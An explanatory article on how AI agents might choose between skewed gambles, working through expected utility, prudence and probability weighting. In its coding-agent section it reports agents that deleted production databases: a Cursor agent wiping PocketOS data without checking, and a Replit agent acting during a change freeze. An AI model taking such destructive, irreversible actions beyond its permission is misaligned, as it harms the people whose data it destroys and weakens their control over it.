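# How AI Agents Choose Between Skewed Gambles: Long Shots, Rare Losses and Risk Aversion

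## What a skewed gamble is and where AI agents meet one

In the theory of choice under risk, a gamble is an option with an uncertain payoff, fully described by its possible payoffs and their probabilities. A gamble is skewed when its payoffs are lopsided. A lottery ticket is skewed because it offers a small chance of a large gain. A flood policy is skewed for the insurer, which collects a modest premium in most years but, in rare years, must pay for a house. Economists have long studied how people choose between such gambles. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to trade, shop or edit files for someone, now face the same kind of choice.

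### Expected value, variance and the price of risk

Suppose a gamble pays 39 or 21 at even odds. The units could be dollars, points or minutes of work saved. Its expected value, or mean, is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability: 0.5 × 39 + 0.5 × 21 = 30. No single play pays 30, but the average over many plays comes close to it.

Variance measures how far the payoffs spread around the mean. It is the average squared distance from the mean. Both payoffs here are 9 away from the mean of 30, so the variance is 81. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 9, and is in the same units as the payoffs.

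These numbers don't determine how much an agent values the gamble. Economists measure that with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. Suppose an agent prefers a sure 29 to the gamble, prefers the gamble to a sure 27, and is indifferent at 28. Its certainty equivalent is 28, so it would give up 2 in expected value to avoid the uncertainty.

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to any gamble with that amount as its expected value. The preference must hold for every gamble, so someone who takes a sure 30 over the gamble above but then pays two dollars for a lottery ticket with an expected value of one dollar is not risk-averse, even though the first choice looks cautious. A risk-neutral agent cares only about expected value, so its certainty equivalent always equals the mean.

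### A third number for the shape

Skewness is the third central moment of the payoffs divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The third central moment is computed like the variance, but with distances from the mean cubed instead of squared. Cubing keeps the sign, so payoffs below the mean count negatively. It also gives payoffs far from the mean much more weight. If one payoff is 27 above the mean and nine are 3 below it, the first contributes 19,683 and the other nine contribute a total of −243. Skewness is positive when the long tail is on the gain side and negative when it is on the loss side.

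For a gamble with two outcomes the formula becomes very simple. Let the higher prize come with probability p, and let d be the gap between the two prizes. The mean then lies pd above the lower prize, which puts the higher prize (1 − p)d above the mean and the lower prize pd below it. From these distances:

- variance = p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²
- third central moment = p(1 − p)³d³ − (1 − p)p³d³ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d³

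Dividing the third central moment by the variance raised to the power 3/2 cancels d³ and leaves

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

The prizes have dropped out, and only p remains. Doubling both prizes, or adding 100 to each, leaves the skewness where it was. At p = ½ it is zero whatever the prizes are. It grows without limit as the higher prize becomes rarer, and swapping p for 1 − p reverses its sign. (With three or more outcomes the spacing of the payoffs matters as well.)

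This makes it easy to build gambles with the same mean and variance but different shapes. For a mean m, a standard deviation s and a chosen p, the higher prize must be m + s√((1 − p)/p) and the lower one m − s√(p/(1 − p)). With m = 30 and s = 9, setting p to 10%, 50% and 90% gives the gambles R (right-skewed), S (symmetric) and L (left-skewed).

| Gamble | Higher prize | Lower prize | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
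|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 57 with 10% | 27 with 90% | 30 | 9 | +2.67 |
| S | 39 with 50% | 21 with 50% | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| L | 33 with 90% | 3 with 10% | 30 | 9 | −2.67 |

The arithmetic for R and L is quick to check:

- R has mean 5.7 + 24.3 = 30, variance 0.1 × 27² + 0.9 × 3² = 81, and skewness 0.8/0.3 = 2.67.
- L has mean 29.7 + 0.3 = 30, variance 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27² = 81, and skewness −0.8/0.3 = −2.67.

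R, S and L have the same mean and variance, so any analysis that uses only those two numbers rates them equally. Many textbook treatments of investment, for example, score an option as its mean minus a penalty for variance. With a penalty of 0.02 per unit of variance, all three gambles score 30 − 1.62 = 28.38, and changing the penalty would still leave their scores equal. But R never pays less than 27, while L can pay 3. Nine times in ten, though, R pays less than its mean and L pays more. Which one is "safer" depends on whether one worries about the worst case or the usual one.

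R and L are also mirror images around 30, since subtracting R's payoffs from 60 gives L's. They therefore have the same kurtosis too, a measure built from fourth powers that captures how much of the spread comes from extreme payoffs. S has a much lower kurtosis, so a choice between R and L is a cleaner test of attitudes to skewness than a choice between R and S.

R is a mild case of a long shot, a gamble with a small chance of a large gain. At p = 1%, the same mean and standard deviation would need prizes of about 119.5 and 29.1, and the skewness would be about 9.8. An agent has a skewness preference if it prefers the more positively skewed of two gambles with equal mean and variance. This preference is separate from whether the agent is risk-averse, as some invented certainty equivalents show. An agent that values R at 29, S at 28 and L at 26 dislikes all three risks but still ranks them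 by skewness. An agent that values R at 32, S at 29 and L at 27 would pay a premium for R and pay to avoid the risk in S and L. An agent that values all three at 28 is risk-averse but has no skewness preference.

### Which AI systems count as deployed agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling outside services. Here, a deployed agent is one whose actions have real consequences for a user or an organisation. A model that picks between R and L on a questionnaire is answering a test question, even if the researcher describes the prizes as money.

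Outside observers can't always tell whether an agent's trades are real. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from its public interface and found a cluster in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, but it could not determine whether anyone executed the trades. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. A Claude model classified the actions and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Irreversible actions are not necessarily harmful, since they include sending an email to a customer.

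### An agent with a brokerage account

On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. The agent trades in a dedicated account and can spend only what the customer deposits there. At launch it could trade only equities. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one, and that the customer could lose the entire investment. According to Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent*, agents were at first limited to long positions, meaning they could buy shares but not bet against them. The comparison site Finder reports that the service has since added options and crypto.

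By late September the product no longer required technical skill. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers were getting access to built-in agents running on OpenAI or Anthropic models. More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts under the earlier, more technical version.

Long shots come up naturally in such an account because the buyer of a share can lose no more than its price, while the price can multiply. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample instruction for a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is considering $100 of an obscure asset that will be worth $1,050 in a year with probability 5% and $50 otherwise. The expected value is $100, the same as keeping the cash, and the skewness is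 about +4.1. A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent, and a risk-averse one would keep the cash. An agent that overweights small probabilities, treating the 5% as if it were more, might well buy.

Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Such a limit makes the gamble smaller but doesn't change its shape. At a $10 stake, every payoff is a tenth as large and the skewness is still 4.1. Options would add gambles with other shapes. A cheap option that pays only if a share soars is a long shot for its buyer. Someone who sells that option without owning the share usually keeps a small fee but occasionally takes a very large loss.

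A purchase in this account would not by itself show the agent's attitude to skewness, since the agent could be following a customer's request for little-known tickers.

### A coding agent and a shortcut

A coding agent can face a gamble like L when it could either clear an obstacle carefully or take a shortcut by deleting something and starting again. In this example, the shortcut has a 99.5% chance of saving 10 minutes and a 0.5% chance of destroying data that take 1,000 minutes to restore. Its expected saving relative to the careful route is 9.95 − 5 = 4.95 minutes, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. But the skewness is about −14, and an agent that dislikes rare losses strongly enough chooses the careful route.

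The answer depends on the size of the loss. Above roughly 1,990 minutes, or 33 hours, the shortcut has the lower expected value, so even a risk-neutral agent would refuse it. The skewness is −14 in either case, because it depends only on the probability. Judging how bad the bad outcome is therefore requires the standard deviation as well as the coefficient of skewness.

In a real case on 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It did so with one call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes the deletion as an attempt to fix a credential mismatch. When the founder asked for an explanation, the model answered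 that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment (a copy for testing) and had not checked. The model wrote that answer afterwards, so it is weak evidence about what led to the deletion.

If the answer is accurate, though, the agent misjudged the odds. It saw no chance of a disaster, so it did not knowingly accept a small risk of one to save a few minutes. An agent that did knowingly accept that risk would look the same from the outside.

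Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered the data and has since added a 48-hour undo window to deletions through this route, which used to take effect immediately. In the invented example, an undo window that cut the loss from 1,000 minutes to 20 would reduce the standard deviation from about 71 minutes to about 2 but leave the skewness at −14.

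Collections of incidents show how bad the losses from such shortcuts can be, but how often they occur is hard to say because the collections omit uneventful cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 records and separates harm that happened from attacks that researchers demonstrated. In one case of actual harm it lists, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving files, and 39% involved deletion. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

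Replaying past incidents gets a little closer. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) ran two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, through reconstructions of ten destructive incidents. Both repeated one of the deletions, which involved a placeholder file, in every session. On the other nine incidents, neither agent did harm in any of its 27 sessions. So the risk may be concentrated in particular situations that an agent fails to recognise, rather than spread evenly over its work. The sample is also small. If the chance of harm were 10% per session, as in gamble L, an agent would still complete 27 sessions without harm about 6% of the time.

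### Does the shape of the payoffs matter to the agent?

Both situations raise the question of whether, and why, an AI agent's choice depends on the shape of the payoffs when mean and variance are held fixed. An agent that reliably picks R over L is responding to something other than mean and variance. It might value each additional unit of payoff in a way that makes deep losses especially bad, or give rare outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. It might also be following an instruction or a habit from training, or have the odds wrong. These explanations predict different behaviour when the gamble changes, and if the behaviour is unwelcome, they require different remedies.

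Much of the available data can't show how models choose between skewed gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) cite Robinhood's agent accounts as an example of why language models' choices matter, then offer the models a sure amount or a 50:50 gamble. When the two had equal expected value, most models took the sure amount, which looks like risk aversion. But a 50:50 gamble has zero skewness whatever its prizes, so the result doesn't show whether the same models would choose R or L.

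## How the curvature of utility produces a taste for skewness

An agent that gets every probability right can still prefer R to L because of how it values each additional unit of payoff. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, represents those values with a utility function u, which assigns a number to every payoff. The agent multiplies the utility of each payoff by its probability, adds these up and picks the gamble with the highest total. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount whose utility equals that gamble's total.

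The shape of u determines the agent's attitude to risk. If u is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. If u is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse. It loses more utility when its payoff falls from 30 to 21 than it gains when its payoff rises from 30 to 39. A concave curve has a negative second derivative, u″. The third derivative, u‴, describes how u″ changes as the payoff rises. When u‴ is positive, the concave curve bends more at low payoffs than at high ones, and in that sense losses make the agent more sensitive to risk.

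### From derivatives to variance and skewness

A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth curve near some point by a polynomial. Around a gamble's mean m, the expansion to third order is

u(x) ≈ u(m) + u′(m)(x − m) + ½u″(m)(x − m)² + ⅙u‴(m)(x − m)³

To get expected utility, average both sides over the gamble's payoffs. The average distance from the mean is zero, so the u′ term drops out. That leaves

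expected utility ≈ u(m) + ½u″(m) × variance + ⅙u‴(m) × third central moment

So u″ determines the response to variance and u‴ the response to skewness. The third central moments of R, S and L are 1,944, 0 and −1,944, so to this order of approximation only the u‴ term can differ between them.

### R, S and L under logarithmic utility

Take u(x) = ln x, and suppose the payoff is all the agent will have. The second derivative is −1/x², which is negative, and the third is 2/x³, which is positive. The exact expected utilities and certainty equivalents are:

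- R: 0.1 × ln 57 + 0.9 × ln 27 = 3.371, the utility of a sure 29.1
- S: 0.5 × ln 39 + 0.5 × ln 21 = 3.354, the utility of a sure 28.6
- L: 0.9 × ln 33 + 0.1 × ln 3 = 3.257, the utility of a sure 26.0

The agent ranks R over S and S over L, so it has a skewness preference. It would also take a sure 30 over any of them, so it is risk-averse. Because it uses the stated probabilities, its preference for R doesn't depend on overweighting the 10% chance of 57. Most of the gap between R and L comes from L's worst outcome. Falling from 30 to 3 lowers utility by 2.30, while rising from 30 to 57 raises it by only 0.64.

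People often avoid risk but seek skewness. This was the most common pattern when Bougherara, Friesen and Nauges (2022), in *Risk-taking and skewness-seeking behavior in a demographically diverse population*, elicited French adults' certainty equivalents for six lotteries with the same mean and kurtosis. Curvature may not fully explain the pattern, since how people respond to probabilities also played a role in the models they fitted.

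The size of the effect depends on what else the agent owns. If the log-utility agent has another 970 in the bank, it values all three gambles at about 29.96, with R only about 0.001 above L. This kind of curvature produces a noticeable taste for skewness only when the stakes are large relative to wealth. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of a bank balance, so anyone who fits a utility function to its choices must assume one.

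### Prudence and downside risk

Economists call an agent with a positive u‴ prudent. The term comes from *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1990), which deals with people who save more when their future income becomes uncertain. With log utility, an extra unit is worth 1/30, or 0.033, to someone who will have 30 for sure. If that person faces gamble S instead, the extra unit is worth the average of 1/39 and 1/21, or 0.037. The uncertainty makes a saved unit about 10% more valuable, although the expected amount is still 30.

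Menezes, Geiss and Tressler reached the same condition in 1980 by comparing distributions. They defined an increase in downside risk as a change that moves spread from high payoffs to low ones without changing the mean or variance. Only an agent with positive u‴ dislikes every such change, as *Direction and Intensity of Risk Preference at the Third Order* recounts.

*Putting Risk in Its Proper Place* (Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger, 2006) defines prudence by a choice between two lotteries, without using derivatives of the utility function. Suppose an agent has 36 and is about to toss a coin. It must attach two harms to the toss: a sure loss of 12, and a separate fair bet that wins or loses 12. It can put them on opposite sides of the coin or on the same side.

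- On opposite sides, heads leaves 24 and tails leaves 48 or 24. Overall the agent gets 24 with 75% and 48 with 25%.
- On the same side, heads leaves 36 and tails leaves 36 or 12. Overall the agent gets 36 with 75% and 12 with 25%.

Both arrangements have mean 30 and variance 108, but the skewness is +1.15 when the harms are apart and −1.15 when they are together. A prudent agent keeps them apart. Under log utility, the certainty equivalent is 28.5 with the harms apart and 27.4 with them together.

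To see why this choice reveals the sign of u‴, write x for initial wealth, k for the sure loss and ε for the fair bet, and let E denote an average over the outcomes of ε. Keeping the harms apart is at least as good when

½u(x − k) + ½E u(x + ε) ≥ ½u(x) + ½E u(x − k + ε)

Let w(x) = E u(x + ε) − u(x), the change in expected utility from adding the bet at wealth x. The inequality then reduces to w(x) ≥ w(x − k), so the bet must not reduce expected utility more at higher wealth than at lower wealth. For this to hold at every x and k, the slope of w, E u′(x + ε) − u′(x), must never be negative. That is true for every fair bet exactly when u′ is convex, meaning that u‴ is never negative.

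### When moments mislead

Prudence is a stronger condition than preferring the higher third moment in particular pairs such as R and L. A prudent agent must prefer to keep the harms apart for every starting wealth, every loss and every fair bet. The resulting pairs can differ in kurtosis as well as skewness. Bougherara and colleagues cite an experiment by Ebert and Wiesen in which most prudent subjects also sought skewness, but some skewness seekers were not prudent.

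A prudent agent also doesn't always choose the gamble with the higher third moment. One counterexample pays 3 with probability 4%, 30 with probability 93.75% and 78 with probability 2.25%. It has the same mean and variance as S, and a skewness of +2.33 compared with zero for S. Yet its certainty equivalent under log utility is only 28.0, against 28.6 for S. The rare 78 raises the third moment a great deal but does little to compensate the agent for the rare 3. *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation* (Chiu, 2010) notes that more downside risk always means a smaller third moment, but the converse doesn't always hold.

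Such reversals are easier to construct when the variances can differ. Brockett and Garven (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Relationship Between Preferences and Moment Orderings*, give examples for any commonly used utility function. In each example, two smooth, single-peaked distributions have the same mean, and the agent prefers the one with more variance and less positive skewness.

The Taylor approximation is also inaccurate when payoffs are far from the mean. For the log-utility agent, it gives certainty equivalents of 29.4, 28.7 and 28.0 for R, S and L. The order is right, but the figure for L is 2 units too high. For the 1% long shot with the same mean and variance, which pays about 119.5 or 29.1, the approximation gives 31.3, while the true figure is 29.5. The estimate is impossible because a risk-averse agent never values a gamble above its expected value. Adding more terms doesn't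 help here, because the series for the logarithm diverges when a payoff is more than twice the mean.

The problem with rankings does not arise for two-outcome gambles, even where the approximation gets their values wrong. Chiu shows that an agent's preferences among these gambles depend only on mean, variance and third moment, and that an agent with positive u‴ prefers the higher third moment when mean and variance are equal. Every prudent expected-utility maximiser therefore ranks R over S over L.

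### Other utility functions

The same three gambles distinguish between several utility functions that economists commonly use. The table gives exact certainty equivalents, again treating the payoff as the agent's whole wealth.

| Utility function | R | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: ln x | 29.1 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| Quadratic: x − 0.005x² | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Exponential: −e^(−0.05x) | 28.6 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
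| Convex: x² | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Convex: x³ | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 |

Quadratic utility has a third derivative of zero, so its expected value depends only on the mean and variance. An agent with this utility dislikes risk but is indifferent among R, S and L. (The formula makes sense only up to a payoff of 100. Beyond that, more money would lower utility.)

Exponential utility has constant absolute risk aversion, which means the amount an agent would give up to avoid a particular gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. Having 970 in the bank, which almost erased the log-utility agent's taste for skewness, would therefore make no difference here. An agent with exponential utility is also prudent, which is a counterexample to the remark by Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, that prudence implies decreasing risk aversion. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger explain that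 decreasing risk aversion implies prudence, but not the reverse, because risk aversion that falls with wealth requires u‴ to be at least (u″)²/u′, and not merely positive.

An agent with convex utility prefers any gamble to receiving its mean for certain. If its utility is x², it doesn't care about skewness, but if its utility is x³, it ranks the gambles in the same order as the log-utility agent. A choice of R over L therefore can't show that an agent is risk-averse. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Trannoy described a class of agents like the x³ one in 2013. *On the Robustness of Higher Order Risk Preferences* explains that these "mixed risk lovers" share the risk-averter's attitude to third-order risk but like additional variance.

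### Lottery tickets and racehorses

None of the risk-averse agents in the table would buy a lottery ticket at a price above its expected value. To explain why someone might, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed a different utility curve in "The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk" (1948). It is concave at low wealth, convex over a middle range and concave again at high wealth. Someone in the lower concave range who judges the odds correctly can insure a house against fire, because the loss falls where the curve is concave, and still buy a lottery ticket, because the prize would raise their wealth through the convex range.

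Racetrack bettors take long shots at poor odds. A dollar on a horse at 30/1 returns only 63 cents on average, according to *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018). A winning bet pays $31 including the stake, so such a horse wins about 2% of the time and the bet's skewness is about +6.8. Early studies explained these bets by a preference for risk. In 1998 Golec and Tamarkin argued that bettors love skewness, not risk, and accept a long shot's variance for the chance of a large prize.

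A cubic utility function with a negative u″ and a positive u‴ at the bettor's current wealth turns convex at some higher wealth. The bettor dislikes small symmetric gambles but still buys some long shots, and so isn't risk-averse by the strict definition, which covers every gamble. *Utility and the Skewness of Return in Gambling* therefore rejects the idea that a risk-averse gambler's trade-off between mean, variance and skewness explains observed betting.

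Ordinary win bets also can't separate a taste for variance from a taste for skewness. A losing bettor always loses the stake, so a bet has only two free quantities, the prize and the chance of winning. The mean and variance determine both, and therefore the skewness. The bettors may also misjudge their chances. *Do Bettors Prefer Long Shots because They Are Risk-Lovers* (Golec and Tamarkin, 1995) found that overconfidence fitted football bets better than a love of risk did. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* attributes the error to tracks suggesting inflated chances for long shots.

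### Can expected utility explain skewness preferences?

Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider (2024), in *Skewness Preferences*, say that the curvature of utility can't produce a preference for skewness. Their claim depends on a definition that compares each two-outcome gamble with a sure payment of its mean. An agent has a skewness preference if, for every mean and variance, there is a threshold of zero or more above which a gamble's skewness leads the agent to take it, and otherwise the agent takes the sure payment. Refusing all symmetric gambles requires a concave utility function, but taking sufficiently skewed ones requires the function to be convex somewhere, so no utility function satisfies the definition.

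The words "every mean and every variance" are essential to this proof. At a single level of wealth, expected utility can produce the pattern. Let d = x − 30 and take

u = d − 0.01d² + 0.0005d³

This function always increases, and it is concave below a payoff of about 36.7 and convex above it. The expected utility is +0.16 for R, −0.81 for S and −1.78 for L, while a sure 30 has a utility of zero, so the agent accepts R and refuses S and L. But if every payoff were 30 higher, including the sure alternative, which would then be 60, the same agent would accept all three gambles. To rule out this kind of expected-utility explanation, an experimenter has to vary the mean or the agent's wealth and find that the pattern persists.

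The objection does not apply if the agent chooses directly between R and L, and Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues concede that prudence is enough to explain a preference for R in that case. They consider that comparison less relevant because they know of no real-world choice between two risks that differ only in the sign of their skewness. But an experimenter can easily offer a language model such a choice.

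Their own evidence comes from 4.45 million decisions in online poker, where a player whose hand depended only on the remaining cards could swap the gamble for 99% of its expected value. Players did so in 20.0% of left-skewed cases and 14.2% of right-skewed ones. A prudent player whose choices are somewhat noisy could show a gap in the same direction, but ordinary curvature looks far too weak to produce one this large. The average gamble was worth about $62, so the swap cost about 62 cents. For a log-utility player with $10,000 and a 25% chance of winning such a gamble, the skewness would be worth about half a cent.

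## Overweighting small chances of large gains

An agent can also prefer R to L because of how it weights probabilities. If its utility is linear but it gives the 10% chance of 57 a weight of 19%, it values R at more than 30. Theories of probability weighting describe agents like this, which multiply the utility of each outcome by a decision weight that can differ from the outcome's probability.

### Why the weights depend on rank

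The obvious way to get such weights, passing each probability through a function w that raises small numbers, can make an agent choose a gamble over a sure amount larger than any of the gamble's payoffs. Suppose w turns 1% into 5.5%, and a gamble has a hundred equally likely payoffs, from 10.00 to 10.99 in steps of 0.01. The weights add up to about 5.5 instead of 1, so an agent with linear utility values the gamble at about 58 and would choose it over a sure 11.

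If each outcome's weight depends only on its own probability and the weights always sum to 1, then w(p) must equal p, as Diecidue and Wakker (2001) prove in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*. The agent is then back to maximizing expected utility and can't overweight small chances.

The economist Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, introduced the solution now known as rank-dependent utility, which transforms cumulative probabilities. (His axioms needed a minor modification, which Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, supplied.) The calculation has three steps:

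1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, find the probability of doing at least that well, and apply w to it.
3. Subtract the corresponding figure for the next better outcome. The difference is the decision weight.

In symbols, with outcomes x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the weight on xᵢ is

πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

and the value of the gamble is the sum of πᵢu(xᵢ). Since w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, the weights are never negative and always sum to 1.

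Diecidue and Wakker illustrate this with a gamble that pays 30, 20 or 10 with probability ⅓ each. A pessimist might have w(⅓) = ⅙ and w(⅔) = ½. The weights on 30, 20 and 10 are then ⅙, ⅓ and ½, and with linear utility the gamble is worth 16.7, less than its expected value of 20. If the 20 becomes 0, the 10 moves up to the middle rank and its weight falls from ½ to ⅓, although its probability hasn't changed.

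A convex w produces pessimism of this kind, and a concave w produces optimism. In many experiments, people's w is concave for small probabilities and convex for larger ones. This "inverse-S" shape gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes and less to those in between.

### The 1992 weighting function

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built rank-dependent weights into their prospect theory, which measures payoffs as gains and losses from a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, call the result cumulative prospect theory. It ranks gains from the best downwards and losses from the worst upwards, with a separate weighting function for each. For gains the function is

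w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ sets the amount of distortion. At γ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. Below 1 the function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, and above 1 it underweights small probabilities. (Below about 0.28 the function no longer rises everywhere, so such values make no sense as estimates.)

| γ | w(1%) | w(10%) | w(50%) | w(90%) |
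|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4% | 6.6% | 48.9% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 14.4% | 48.3% | 83.7% |
| 0.61 | 5.5% | 18.6% | 42.1% | 71.2% |

The last row uses the median estimate from an experiment in which 25 graduate students chose between gambles and lists of sure amounts. Their certainty equivalents exceeded the expected value for 78% of the gambles that offered a 10% or smaller chance of a gain. When the chance was 50% or more, 88% of their certainty equivalents fell below the expected value. The median value function for gains was x^0.88, which is only slightly concave.

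### A 1% chance of 1,000

A long shot that pays 1,000 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 10. An agent with the median human estimates gives the prize a weight of 5.5%. The value of the prize is 1,000^0.88 = 436.5, and 5.5% of that is about 24.1. This is the value of a sure 37, so the certainty equivalent is almost four times the expected value. The certainty equivalent would be 5.3 with the slight curvature but no weighting, and 55 with the weighting and linear utility.

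The same agent looks cautious when the odds are even. It values a 50% chance of 20, which also has an expected value of 10, at about 7.5. It weights the 50% chance of winning as 42%, and curvature lowers the value a little further.

The figure of $37 is rough. Tversky and Kahneman say that their function fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, which excludes 1%, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. Their students' median valuations were $10 for a 1% chance of $200 and $12 for a 1% chance of $400, while the fitted formula gives about $7.40 and $14.90. The students' valuations rose much more slowly than the prize, so they might well have valued a 1% chance of $1,000 at less than $37. But someone who would pay $12 for a 1% chance of $400 should pay at least that for the same chance of $1,000, and $12 is still more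 than that gamble's expected value of $10.

The students received a flat fee whatever they chose, but the effect doesn't seem to disappear when the gambles are for real money. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students in the high-stakes condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, they priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value.

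### R, S and L under probability weighting

To isolate the effect of the weights, keep γ = 0.61 but make utility linear. A two-outcome gamble is then worth its lower prize plus w(p) times the gap between the prizes:

- R: 27 + 0.186 × 30 = 32.6
- S: 21 + 0.421 × 18 = 28.6
- L: 3 + 0.712 × 30 = 24.4

The agent gives L's bad outcome a weight of 1 − 0.712, or almost 29%, although its probability is 10%. This agent ranks the gambles in the same order as the log-utility agent in the previous section, but for a different reason.

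| Agent | R | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, true probabilities | 29.1 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| Linear utility, γ = 0.61 | 32.6 | 28.6 | 24.4 |

Both agents value S at about 28.6. An experimenter who offers only this even-odds gamble against sure amounts would conclude they have the same attitude to risk. A choice between R and a sure 30 distinguishes them, because only the weighting agent takes R.

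The weighting agent also meets the strict definition of skewness preference by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, which no utility function can satisfy on its own. It chooses a two-outcome gamble over a sure payment of the mean whenever w(p) is greater than p, where p is the probability of the higher prize. With γ = 0.61, this happens when p is below about 34%, which corresponds to a skewness above about 0.68. The threshold is the same for every mean and variance, as the definition requires.

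These results treat all the payoffs as gains from zero. If the agent instead takes the sure 30 as its reference point, R offers a 10% chance of gaining 27 and a 90% chance of losing 3. The full 1992 model makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain and uses γ = 0.69 for the probabilities of losses. On a scale where keeping the 30 is worth zero, it gives R −1.2, S −4.2 and L −5.1. The agent still ranks R first but would rather keep the 30 than accept any of them. An agent that refuses R may therefore still overweight small chances of large gains.

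Loss aversion can also be mistaken for a preference for skewness. In the poker data that Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues analysed, players facing left-skewed gambles could usually take a sure payment larger than what they had put into the pot. Controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of skewness by about half, though it remained highly significant.

### Weights and mistaken beliefs

An agent that gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5% doesn't necessarily believe that the chance is 5.5%. It may state the probability correctly but give the outcome more importance when choosing. Diecidue and Wakker allow that a pessimist's weights could come either from an irrational belief that bad things happen more often than they do or from a deliberate decision to give bad outcomes more importance.

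Overestimating a small chance and overweighting it can lead to the same purchase. Take the obscure asset from the first section, which costs $100 and will be worth $1,050 with probability 5% and $50 otherwise. An agent with linear utility that wrongly puts the chance at 13% values the asset at about $180 and buys it. An agent that knows the chance is 5% but gives it a weight of 13%, as the 1992 function does, does the same. If both agents then see convincing evidence that the chance is 5%, the first should stop buying, but the second has no new reason to stop because it already knew the chance.

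Changing a rare event's rank among the payoffs also distinguishes an agent that overweights the event from one that overestimates its probability. Under the 1992 function, an event with a 1% probability has a weight of 5.5% if it brings the best payoff and 8.8% if it brings the worst. If it brings a middling payoff, with a 50% chance of something better, its weight is only 0.5%. An agent that simply believed the event had a 5.5% chance would give it the same weight in all three cases.

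The poker players could see their odds on the screen before choosing, so ignorance of the odds probably doesn't explain their choices. Curvature, weighting and loss aversion remain possible explanations.

### Salience: weights that depend on the alternative

In rank-dependent utility, a gamble has the same value whatever the agent compares it with. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, propose instead that attention goes to the situations in which the options differ most, and that these receive extra weight. They measure the contrast between payoffs x and y with functions such as

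salience = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

where θ is a small positive number. A given difference stands out more when the payoffs are small, so 3 against 30 is more salient than 57 against 30. The agent ranks the possible pairs of payoffs by salience, multiplies the probability of the k-th most salient pair by δ^k, with δ between 0 and 1, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At δ = 1 there is no distortion.

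With their illustrative values, δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1, compare R with a sure 30. The contrast between 57 and 30 has a salience of 0.31, and the one between 27 and 30 only 0.05. The chance of 57 therefore gets a weight of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 13.7%, and R is worth 31.1. For S and L the lower payoff is the more salient one, which makes them worth 28.4 and 28.9. The agent takes R and refuses the other two, as the weighting agent does. (L comes out above S because this version uses only the order of the saliences and ignores how far apart they are.)

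The theories disagree about some long shots, because salience theory overweights a rare prize only if the prize stands out. Bordalo and colleagues asked subjects to choose between a sure $20 and a 5% chance of $400. The 1992 estimates value the gamble at about $40, so the agent should take it. But in salience theory, the agent should refuse, because getting nothing instead of $20 is a starker contrast than getting $400 instead of $20. About 80% of subjects refused. When every payoff was $2,080 higher, so that the gamble paid either $2,480 or $2,080 and the sure amount was $2,100, about 65% took the gamble. A weighting theory can reproduce this shift only with a much more concave value function than x^0.88.

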